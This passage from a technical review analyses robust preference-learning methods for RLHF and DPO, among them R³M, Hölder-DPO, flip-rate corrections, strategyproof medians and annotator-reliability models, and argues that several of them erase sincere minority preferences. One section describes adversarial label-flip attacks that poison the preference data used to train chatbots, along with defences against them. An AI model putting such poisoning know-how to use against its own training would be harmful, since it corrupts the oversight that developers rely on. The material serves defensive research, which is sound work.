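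Huber's classic estimator of an average has the same structure. Giving each observation in a least-squares fit its own correction, putting an L1 penalty on the corrections and minimizing over them produces Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Here, though, if λ is below one half, c is positive, so the cap also applies to some labels that the model already agrees with. At λ = 0.2, every label with a predicted probability under 80% pulls with the same force of 0.2.

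### The recovery theorem

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the rewards are recoverable in a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses and a separate, bounded score for each of the d prompt–response pairs. Of the n labels, s have a true correction other than zero, which may take any value up to a constant. With high probability, the mean squared error of the fitted margins is then at most

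$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,d}{n}\right),$$

where C₀ is a constant and γ depends on the limits placed on scores and corrections. Ordinary fitting on clean data has an error of order d/n, so corruption leaves the rate unchanged as long as s is no larger than about d. The error still vanishes with more data if s grows more slowly than n.

A fixed share of bad annotators does not meet that condition. If a share ε of the labels is bad, the bound levels off at 16ε/γ². Since γ is at most 1/4, this limit is at least 256ε. For ε = 5%, it is at least 12.8, which allows a typical error of 3.6 points in every margin.

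The theorem also supports R³M less than it appears to, because its penalty is too large to allow any corrections. It sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the logistic terms over n labels, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formulas above. The threshold log(1/λ − 1) is then minus infinity, and every δ is zero. The proof needs a penalty at least as large as the largest possible gradient of any label's loss, and under such a penalty a correction never lowers the objective. The estimator is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded scores, which the theorem shows can tolerate a few corruptions of limited size. The evidence for capping the loss comes from experiments.

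### Experiments with robots and chatbots

For the robot-control tests, Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on comparisons that a program labelled using the true reward. They corrupted the labels in three ways. "Stochastic" noise draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards divided by a temperature τ. "Myopic" noise gives more weight to the end of each clip, and "irrational" noise reverses the labels on the pairs whose true rewards differ most. They measured performance as the robot's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

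R³M beat ordinary training in every setting except the HalfCheetah robot with 6.25% of labels reversed irrationally, where ordinary training reached 0.94 and R³M 0.90. With stochastic noise at τ = 2, R³M raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 for the Ant robot and from 0.41 to 0.65 for Hopper. When irrational noise reversed a quarter of the labels, R³M still scored higher (0.21 against 0.09, 0.26 against 0.21 and 0.16 against 0.08), but both methods had essentially failed.

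Some of the advantage may come from tuning. The experimenters tried nine values of λ for each setting and kept the one whose robot performed best, while ordinary training had no corresponding parameter. The gains under stochastic noise are also hard to attribute to removing corruption, because those labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. With enough data, an ordinary fit would recover the true rewards divided by τ.

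The language experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the chatbot to its probability under a fixed reference model. The difference between two scores replaces the reward margin in the logistic loss, so every calculation about margins still applies. Bukharin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on two human-labelled datasets, without adding noise, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its answers to 800 prompts with the reference model's. R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarization. A simpler method trains once, drops the pairs with small learned margins and trains again. It reached 62.6% in summarization but only 55.1% in dialogue.

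R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign that the corrected labels are errors. But a judge with mainstream preferences would also disagree with labels from annotators who sincerely hold minority preferences.

### A 65–35 vote under the cap

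Take one pair that all hundred annotators have labelled, and let the model set its margin freely. A share p of them, more than half, prefer A. If λ is below p, the labels for B reach the cap and the labels for A do not, so the two pulls balance when p(1 − σ(m)) = (1 − p)λ. Solving for the margin gives

$$m = \log\left(\frac{p}{\lambda(1-p)} - 1\right).$$

For the disputed comparison, with p = 0.65 and λ = 0.2, the margin is log 8.29 = 2.11. Ordinary fitting gives this vote a margin of 0.62, and gives 2.20 to a vote of 90 to 10. Under the capped loss the disputed question therefore looks nearly settled, with a predicted 89% for A where 65% of people chose it. (The 90–10 vote rises as well, to 3.78.)

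Removing the fifteen bad annotators first would make the distortion worse. The sincere votes alone, 60 to 25, give a margin of 0.88 under the ordinary loss and 2.40 under the cap. With the cap, even a vote of 51 to 49 gives 1.44, and at an exact tie every margin between −1.39 and 1.39 fits equally well. The median of the annotators' margins jumped between the two camps for much the same reason: the size of each dissent hardly matters once the cap applies.

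The corrections do not distinguish sincere minority labels from coin flips either. All 35 labels for B on the disputed comparison receive δ = 3.50. With the ten labels flagged on a shared comparison, that makes 45 suspect labels, of which 25 are sincere. The ten coin flips that matched the majority's answer are not flagged.

The effect on a chatbot depends on the next stage of training. In the standard set-up, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(m/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B and β is 1, B's share is 35% under the ordinary loss and 11% under the capped one. At β = 0.1, a common setting, B's share is already below 1% under the ordinary loss, so the cap can reduce it only slightly.

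The calculation assumes many labels per pair and a freely adjustable margin. With one label per pair, a similar effect should appear if disputed pairs share a recognisable feature, such as a political topic, because the network then gives them similar margins and their labels act together as a vote. It is unclear how closely a real network follows the formula, but the choice of λ matters more. At λ = 0.65 or above, a 65–35 vote keeps its margin of 0.62, and a 90–10 vote rises to 2.55 at most. Bukharin and colleagues searched λ values between 0.65 and 0.85 for their language model on summarization, so the margin for a 65–35 vote would not have changed there. In 23 of the 27 robot settings, however, they selected a value below 0.65.

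### Influence that falls back to zero

A cap limits the influence of an implausible label but never removes it. At λ = 0.2, a label to which the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability has exactly as much influence as one to which it assigns 70%. If bad labels all err in the same direction, their influence adds up. Robust statistics also has redescending estimators, for which a data point's influence first grows with its distance from the rest and then falls back to zero. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that DPO and four of its variants lack this property, and proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss that has it.

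Write σ for the predicted probability of a label. Hölder-DPO minimises the average over labels of

$$-(1+\gamma)\,\sigma^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma^{1+\gamma},$$

where γ now stands for a setting chosen by the developer, 2 by default. The pull of a label on its margin is γ(1 + γ)σ^γ(1 − σ)². At γ = 2 it is 0.375 when the margin is zero, 0.066 at a margin of −2 and less than 0.001 at −5. The proof that mislabelled pairs lose their influence assumes that a model trained on clean data would give them a negligible σ^γ. Sincere dissent can come close to meeting that description. To someone with a margin of +2, a minority label has a probability of 12%, and 12% squared is about 1.4%.

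At the default setting, γ = 2, a label's pull is 6σ²(1 − σ)², which does not change if σ and 1 − σ trade places. Labels for A and labels for B therefore pull equally hard at every margin, so on a pair with many labels the majority always wins. A 51–49 vote, like a 65–35 vote, drives the margin up without limit, more and more slowly, until training stops. At γ = 1, the pulls from a 65–35 vote balance at exactly 65%, as under the ordinary loss. Above γ = 2, the outcome also depends on where training starts. At γ = 4, a 65–35 vote for A ends in favour of B if the initial margin is below −0.31, because the loss then discounts the labels for A too heavily for their greater number to compensate.

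This behaviour comes from an approximation. The loss derives from the density power divergence, a robust measure of the distance between two distributions. When the divergence is computed over both possible answers to a pair, it is smallest at a predicted 65%, whatever γ is. Hölder-DPO instead estimates one of the divergence's terms from the observed labels alone, an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues themselves call coarse.

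They also use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong. If the fit ignores bad labels, it matches only the clean share 1 − ε of the data. Adding a scale factor to the model and solving for its best value gives an estimate of that share. The procedure then ranks all labels by predicted probability and flags the lowest ones, up to the estimated number of wrong labels. If training on the hundred annotators' labels continues until the margins are large, the predicted probabilities are close to 0 for 10% of the labels on shared comparisons and 35% on disputed ones. The estimated contamination is then 22.5% instead of the true 15%, and the procedure flags the same 45 labels as R³M, including all 25 from the minority. On Anthropic's HH dataset, with no added flips, it estimated about 25% contamination, some of which may be sincere dissent.

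The procedure works well on artificial errors. In one test, Fujisawa and colleagues had a sentiment classifier choose the more positive of two film-review continuations, kept only the pairs with a clear difference and reversed up to 40% of the labels at random. The estimated share of reversed labels was accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that. With 40% reversed, the estimate was 24%, but 93% of the flagged labels were wrong. The setting γ = 1, which preserves vote shares, did worse, with a precision of 64% and a lower average reward (0.90 against 0.94). This is expected, since every division of opinion in this test is an error. Hölder-DPO also scored higher than DPO (64.7% against 60.2%, according to a GPT-4 judge) with a larger chatbot of 12 billion parameters and 40% of labels reversed.

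### Inverting an assumed flip rate

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can undo the errors by arithmetic, without deciding which labels they are. If a fraction q* of people prefer A, and each label is reversed with probability η, the observed share is q = (1 − η)q* + η(1 − q*), so

$$q^* = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, builds this inversion into the loss. It gives the ordinary loss for each label a weight of (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) and subtracts the loss for the opposite label with a weight of η/(1 − 2η). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, invert the flips inside the logarithm. Their unbiased reward-model loss is

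$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Both losses lead to the same corrected share when q lies between η and 1 − η. If more than 1 − η of the labels agree, the inversion gives a share above 100%. Robust DPO's loss then falls without limit as the margin grows, while the loss of Wang and colleagues levels off. Under Wang and colleagues' loss, the gradient from a label also shrinks back toward zero when the model strongly contradicts that label. At η = 0.2, the gradient's size peaks at one third, at a margin of −0.69.

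The table compares the fitted margins for three votes.

| Vote | Ordinary loss | R³M, λ = 0.2 | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 3.78 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 65 to 35 | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 | no limit |
| 51 to 49 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 0.05 | 0.07 | no limit |

With the right flip rate, the correction represents the minority well. On the shared comparisons, 10% of the labels are wrong. Assuming that rate everywhere raises the disputed margin from 0.62 to 0.79, closer to the 0.88 among sincere annotators. It falls slightly short because the five reversers always oppose the majority, which random flips would not do. An assumed rate of 20% overshoots 0.88, and from 35% upwards the correction treats the 65–35 vote as unanimous.

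Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend overestimating the noise rate rather than underestimating it. They prove that training with the loss still gives the right answer when the assumed rate exceeds the true one, a property they call parameter downward compatibility. They also suggest that where the noise varies from pair to pair, a developer can set a single rate high enough for the noisiest pair. The proof assumes that every pair has one true answer, which everybody would give without noise. If so, overestimating the noise does no harm, because certainty is the correct result. For the hundred annotators, an assumed rate of 40% turns any majority above 60% into certainty.

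The experiments suit that assumption. Wang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the pick with a default response. On summarization data with 40% of the labels reversed, the picks of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B won 77.5% of the time with their loss, 69.1% with the ordinary loss and 68.6% with the reward-model version of robust DPO. They tuned each method's parameters, so we can't tell from these figures how a badly guessed noise rate would have performed. When they trained the chatbot directly on the same data, a distributionally robust variant of DPO did better than theirs, at 82.9% against 77.2%.

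### Attackers who choose their labels

Capping the pull on the margin only partly limits an attacker, because a label's effect on the model's parameters is that pull multiplied by how strongly the parameters influence the margin. An attacker who can choose which labels to reverse will pick pairs where this second factor is large. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design a defence for this case. They study DPO with a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation. Reversing a label then shifts its gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, at every stage of training. The length of this shift does not depend on which response won.

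A defender can therefore rank all pairs by potential damage before training, without guessing which labels are false. One version of the method removes the K highest-ranked pairs, where K is an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. A softer version only reduces their weight. Yang and colleagues bound how far the resulting gradient can be from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. Part of the bound accounts for the clean information lost through removal, and the rest accounts for reversed labels among the remaining pairs. The guarantee fails if K is below the actual number of reversed labels, but setting K too high discards more good data.

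They tested both versions on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels reversed, a rate they describe as a stress test rather than realistic. When the attack reversed exactly the highest-ranked pairs, removal reduced the divergence from the cleanly trained policy from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version reduced it to 0.064. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, the gain was small. With a penalty on moving away from the reference parameters, the divergence was 0.118 with removal and 0.130 without it. In other experiments with smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack.

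Because the ranking ignores the labels, this defence is not biased against minority voters on the pairs it keeps, so a 65–35 vote stays 65–35. But it may remove disputed pairs altogether, since responses that express opposed views could easily have very different features. The model's scores for such responses would then depend on what it learned from less contentious pairs.

### Random flips contain no minority

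Most of the evidence for these losses comes from experiments that reverse labels and measure how well the method recovers the original preferences. Those preferences come from one classifier's scores in the film-review test and from one reward function in the robot tests, so any label that contradicts them is an error by construction. A method that erased all dissent by always following the majority would get a perfect score. A method that preserved dissent would too, if it was also robust to the reversed labels, so these tests cannot distinguish between the two.

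The form of the noise can change which method looks robust. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's HH dataset either at random or by response length, the latter to create a bias towards shorter answers. Their method gives less weight to pairs whose margins drop most under a small unfavourable shift in the model's parameters. It was the most accurate with both kinds of noise. The distributionally robust variant of DPO fell below ordinary DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%.

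Length-dependent flips look much more like a minority preference than random flips do, because they concentrate on recognisable pairs and all favour the shorter answer. People who sincerely prefer short answers would produce much the same pattern. Cho and colleagues count resistance to this pattern as success, which is correct in their experiment because they added the flips themselves.

An accuracy score would also not reveal the distortion in the worked example. The models trained with the ordinary loss and with R³M both prefer A on the disputed comparison, which is correct if the majority's answer is the standard. To detect the change from 0.62 to 2.11, an experimenter would have to include two groups with known, opposed preferences and compare the fitted margins with the actual split between the groups.

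## Limiting or weighting each annotator's influence

The losses in the previous section treat a label the same way regardless of who gave it. A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can limit how far any one person can move the scores, without judging who is reliable. Alternatively, the developer can estimate each person's reliability from their record and weight their labels accordingly.

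### A median of personal reward models

Even annotators with sincere preferences can gain by exaggerating them. Suppose two annotators judge answers by two features, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The first cares only about feature 1, with weights (1, 0), and the second only about feature 2, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has feature values (½, ½) and answer b has (¾, 0). If both label honestly, the total reward is 1 for a and ¾ for b, so the developer picks a, which is worth ½ to the first annotator. If the first annotator instead labels as though feature 2 were bad, with weights (1, −1), the totals appear to be ½ for a and ¾ for b. The developer then picks b, which is worth ¾ to the first annotator.

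Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* against a recent method that maximizes total reward. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting their preferences. The paper also proves that a single strategic annotator can make the reward-maximizing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

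Their alternative is the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates):

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each annotator's comparisons, with one weight for each of d known features.
2. Draw a confidence region around each person's fitted weights.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Each person's true weights could lie anywhere in their region, so this step gives a set of possible medians.
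4. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable median in that set.

The proof assumes that a policy can set the average value of each feature independently of the others. With exact estimates, the best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. The direction of each feature is therefore decided by majority vote. An annotator in the majority has nothing to gain by lying, and one in the minority could only add to the majority by lying. The features of real answers can't all be set independently. For example, a developer can't make an answer much more detailed without also making it longer.

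Without some restriction of this kind, every strategyproof method for k annotators in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

### What the median needs and what it ignores

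Because the developer only has estimates of people's weights, the method is approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i can gain no more by misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is a constant and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The factor κᵢ is large if the annotator's comparisons say little about the features of some possible policy. Standard guarantees for RLHF only need good coverage of the best policy. This one needs coverage of every policy, since a false report could steer the result towards any of them.

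If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where κ* measures how well the worst-covered annotator's data represent the best policy. The second term contains the number of annotators, k. A developer who doubles k therefore needs about four times as many comparisons from each person to keep this term constant, or eight times as many in total.

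Few datasets come close. The basic version of the confidence region requires a person's comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space, which takes at least d of them. The 67 comparisons from the median contributor to Community Alignment could therefore support at most 67 features, while the internal representations of a language model usually have thousands. (A penalty on large weights makes the calculation possible with fewer comparisons, but doesn't supply the missing information.)

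If preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, the first term shrinks as annotators are added, because the median of their weights approaches the mean. In the Pell Grant example, however, adding students in the same proportions would leave the median at −1 and the mean at +2.2, because the median does not reflect how much the poorer students have at stake.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine preferences that people have already reported, leaving estimation aside. It proves that two rules are strategyproof: a majority vote on each query, and random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Applied to the hundred annotators, random dictatorship would give the minority's answer on 35% of disputed comparisons and a bad answer on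 10% of shared ones. Each person has a 1% chance of being picked, so the 25 dissenters keep their full share of influence, as do the ten coin-flippers and five reversers.

### Outputs with few ratings

When only one person has scored an output, the median is that person's score, so that person alone determines the result. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Robust Sparse Voting*, for votes where each person scores a small part of a very long list. They look for a rule under which removing any one voter changes no score by more than a chosen amount L, a property they call L-Lipschitz resilience. Under such a rule, a group of F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median is L-Lipschitz resilient for any L.

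Their quadratically regularized median does. It is the value of z that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{n}|z-\theta_n|,$$

where θₙ is the score from voter n and the sum includes only people who scored the output. The sum alone would give the ordinary median, and the first term pulls the result towards zero. Each voter's term has a slope of at most 1 in either direction, while the slope of the first term changes by 1/L for each unit of z. Removing a voter therefore shifts the minimum by at most L. If a single voter reports a score of 1,000, the result is L, and if ten voters do so, it is 10L.

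At the minimum, z/L equals the number of scores above z minus the number below, unless z equals somebody's score. With the hundred annotators' margins from the earlier example and L = 0.02, a disputed comparison has 60 margins above the estimate and 40 below, so the estimate is 20 × 0.02 = 0.40. A shared comparison has 85 above and 15 below, which gives 70 × 0.02 = 1.40. The ordinary median is +2 in both cases. With a small L, the estimate behaves like a vote count, and the minority affects it. Without the minority's 25 annotators, the disputed estimate would be 0.90. At L = 0.1 or above, both estimates are +2 and the minority has no influence.

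A small L also limits sincere annotators as much as malicious ones. If four sincere annotators label a comparison and all have a margin of +2, the estimate at L = 0.02 is only 0.08.

Allouah and colleagues also construct a robust version of the mean, which clips scores to a range around the regularized median. The range widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ and at least 8Δ/L people have voted, the result is the exact mean. In the Pell Grant example, Δ is 10 and there are 85 students, so L must be at least 0.94 to meet this condition. The poorer students' stakes then count in full, but the guarantee is too weak to rule out three liars reversing the mean of +2.2.

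### Different personal scales

People also use rating scales differently, and sparse data make this harder to correct. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, four alternatives have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. All voters share the same preferences, but the two halves of the group use scales with different zero points and units. One half scores only the first three alternatives, as −3, −2 and 0. The other half scores only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. The average scores are −3, −1, 2 and 6, so the largest gap is between the last two alternatives, although the largest gap in the true scores is between the middle two.

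Stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the averages become 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1 when the correct values are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods which rescale each voter in isolation cannot, in general, recover even unanimous preferences. Their algorithm, Mehestan, compares pairs of voters on alternatives that both have scored, brings the scores to a common scale and then applies the robust medians and means.

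Personal reward models have a similar problem, because the size of a fitted Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistent the annotator is. An annotator who makes few slips gets larger scores than one with the same tastes who makes many. Mehestan's guarantee requires every pair of voters to have scored at least two of the same alternatives and to have distinguished between them. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator. If the comparisons had been assigned at random, two annotators would share about three on average, and some pairs would share none.

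### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Limits on influence apply equally to careful and careless people. To treat them differently, a developer has to estimate who is reliable, usually without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. In its simplest "one-coin" version, every comparison has one correct answer, and annotator i gives it with probability pᵢ. Annotators make mistakes independently of one another, and each annotator's error rate is the same on every comparison.

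If the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the votes. Starting from even odds, each vote for A adds

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

to the log-odds that A is correct, and each vote for B subtracts it. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. At 50% the weight is zero. At 10% it is −2.20, because answers that are usually wrong become informative when reversed. In practice nobody knows the accuracies, so an algorithm alternates between two steps. It infers the likely answers from the current weights, then re-estimates each person's accuracy from those answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

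MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, models careless annotation. It assumes that on each item, an annotator either gives the correct label or "spams" by drawing a label from a personal distribution that ignores the item. The annotator's competence is the probability that they give the correct label rather than spam. Someone who always clicks the left button has zero competence and a distribution concentrated on one label. Competence can't be negative, so MACE can ignore the labels of an annotator who consistently reverses them, but can't flip them back.

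### Weights for the hundred annotators

In the 100-annotator example, both methods will infer that the majority's answer is correct on essentially every comparison, so each person's estimated accuracy is how often they agree with that answer. The 60 majority annotators always agree, which would give them an infinite weight. If the developer limits estimated accuracies to between 5% and 95%, each majority annotator has a weight of 2.94, each of the five reversers has a weight of −2.94, and the coin-flippers, who agree half the time, have a weight of zero.

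Minority annotators disagree only on the disputed comparisons, but these are half of the total, so their weight is also zero, exactly like a random clicker's. Their weight depends on how many of the comparisons happen to be disputed:

| Share of comparisons disputed | Minority annotator's agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.41 |
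| 90% | 10% | −2.20 |

When 60% of comparisons are disputed, the method reverses the minority's sincere labels. A minority annotator's vote for B on a disputed comparison becomes 0.41 of a vote for A. On a shared comparison, the same person's vote for A counts against A, even though every sincere annotator supports it. (MACE would leave this annotator's competence at zero.) Only the choice of comparisons differs between the rows of the table, so a developer who deliberately collects labels on questions that divide people will lower the minority's weight.

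A positive weight doesn't preserve the minority's view either. When 10% of comparisons are disputed, the weighted votes on a disputed comparison add up to about 191 for A and 55 for B. The difference of 136 is the log-odds that A is the one correct answer, not a reward margin or a measure of support. The model therefore gives A a probability of almost 1, although 25 of the 85 sincere annotators prefer B.

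### Reliability as a rank-one matrix

There is another way to estimate accuracy, which uses only how often pairs of annotators agree. Let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, so that a perfect annotator has a skill of 1, a coin-flipper 0 and a perfect reverser −1. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, and under the one-coin model this gives

$$2\,P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) - 1 = s_i s_j.$$

Suppose that annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The products of their skills are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and the first annotator has a skill of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, assuming the skill is positive. The same calculation, which doesn't require an answer key, gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two.

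The table of these products for all pairs is a rank-one matrix, so every column is a multiple of the same list of skills. Entries are missing for annotators with no tasks in common. An adversarial annotator who doesn't follow the model can corrupt a whole row and column. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, recover the other annotators' skills by filtering out extreme values. For each annotator j who shares tasks with annotator i, dividing the pair's entry by the current estimate of j's skill gives an estimate of i's skill. The algorithm drops the F largest and F smallest of these estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for all annotators until the values settle. It works on absolute values and determines the signs afterwards.

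If no annotator shares tasks with more than F corrupted annotators, recovery is possible exactly when the network of shared tasks is well enough connected. This means that, of any two separate groups of annotators, at least one has a member who shares tasks with 2F + 1 or more annotators outside the group. When tasks are assigned randomly to n annotators, the tolerated share of adversaries is roughly 1/(2 log log n). This share falls toward zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% for ten billion annotators.

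Ma and Olshevsky tested the algorithm on 17 public crowdsourcing datasets, to which they added corrupted workers at random, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Compared with majority voting and a dozen published methods, it had the lowest error on 16 of the datasets. The exception was a dataset in which the ordinary workers were unreliable. On several large datasets, the algorithm still worked when about half of the workers were corrupted. Other methods did better on some of the original datasets, without the added corrupted workers. In simulations, the most harmful adversaries gave some correct answers, coordinated with each other and shared tasks with many people.

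The filter can also remove the evidence that would distinguish the minority from the coin-flippers. In the 100-annotator example, the expected matrix entry is 1 for two minority members, who always agree, and 0 for a minority member and a majority member, who agree half the time. Comparisons with the 60 majority members therefore imply that a minority member has no skill, while comparisons with the other 24 minority members imply that the same person has skill. If F is 24 or more, the algorithm discards those 24 estimates as extreme. The matrix doesn't have rank one, because no single list of skills can describe two groups that agree perfectly among themselves and at chance level with each other.

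### Learning rewards and reliability together

A reward model needs scores for outputs as well as an answer to each comparison. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate both at once by putting a competence β between −1 and 1 into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B \mid \text{annotator } s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

An older model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a fixed probability of reversing the label, no matter how obvious the choice is. In the newer method, mistakes become rarer as the margin between the two outputs grows. An annotator with a competence of 0.5 picks the better output 56% of the time at a margin of 0.5, and 88% of the time at a margin of 4. Unlike Crowd-BT, the newer method doesn't need questions with known answers to set its starting values.

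The algorithm introduces an auxiliary random variable for each label, which turns the logistic likelihood into a quadratic one. With the rewards held fixed, the best competence is then

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where dᵢ is the score of the output the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and κᵢ is a positive number calculated from the previous estimates. With the competences fixed, the rewards follow from a system of linear equations. The products of competences and rewards again form a rank-one matrix, and Shejole and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough data, each of these quadratic problems has no bad local solutions. The algorithm as a whole is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the likelihood. They report that it did better than several earlier methods on real and synthetic data, and that it remained robust to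 spammers and adversaries.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a neural reward model. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL (preference-based reinforcement learning), learns a trust weight for each annotator. A positive weight keeps the annotator's labels, a weight near zero nearly removes their influence, and a negative weight reverses the labels.

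The likelihood stays the same if all the rewards and all the trust weights change sign, so the data alone can't determine which of the two solutions is right. Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that gives every clip the same score, which makes the first training step an ordinary pooled fit. Later steps raise the trust of annotators who agree with that fit and lower it for the rest. They tested this with four simulated annotators who each labelled 256 pairs, repeating every test 200 times:

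| Annotators | Correct direction, equal starting scores | Correct direction, large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal.

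With one adversary among four annotators, a simulated robot arm trained with TriTrust-PBRL pushed an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, against 100% when trained on the true reward. The best competing method succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and two others stayed near zero. None of the competing methods used annotator identities. A Dawid–Skene variant that did, tested on a simulated walking task, levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL. On the same task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random annotators with an adversary raised the return from 263 to 533, because consistently reversed labels are informative.

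Both of these methods weight agreement by the size of the reward margin. βₛ has the same sign as the sum of the dᵢ, so one disagreement at a margin of 2 cancels two agreements at a margin of 1. A sincere annotator who agrees with the current scores on 60% of comparisons could still get a negative weight if the other 40% have twice the margin.

In the 100-annotator example, this weighting helps the minority at first. The pooled fit has margins of 2.20 on shared comparisons and 0.62 on disputed ones, so the minority's agreements count for more than its disagreements and it gets some trust, unlike the coin-flippers. But the majority gets more trust, which raises the margins on disputed comparisons and so lowers trust in the minority. If every sincere annotator has a margin of 2 in one direction or the other, trust in the minority settles at zero. With 60% of comparisons disputed, that trust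 settles below zero.

### Reliability weighting for chatbots

Huang and colleagues apply the full Dawid–Skene model to chatbot comparisons. The model gives each annotator a 3 × 3 table with the probability of answering "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true preference, rather than a single accuracy. The table can therefore represent someone who often chooses "tie" to avoid committing. The annotator's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of a correct answer. On MultiPref these scores average 0.646. Most of those below 0.4 belong to people who gave very few labels, so a low score often reflects too little data rather than poor work.

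The method then replaces each comparison's labels with the most probable true preference and discards inferred ties. It gives the remaining comparisons less weight in training if reliable annotators disagreed on them. With a scaling coefficient of 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, a 90–10 vote 0.74 and a 65–35 vote 0.53. The weight changes how strongly the model learns from a comparison, but the label is still entirely the majority's. If a pair has only that one label, training pushes the margin in the same direction at any positive weight.

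Compared with simple averaging, inferred ties rose from 12% to 29% of comparisons on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues regard the additional ties as ambiguous cases that would have added noise. But when a real dispute is evenly split, discarding the comparison means the chatbot learns nothing from either side.

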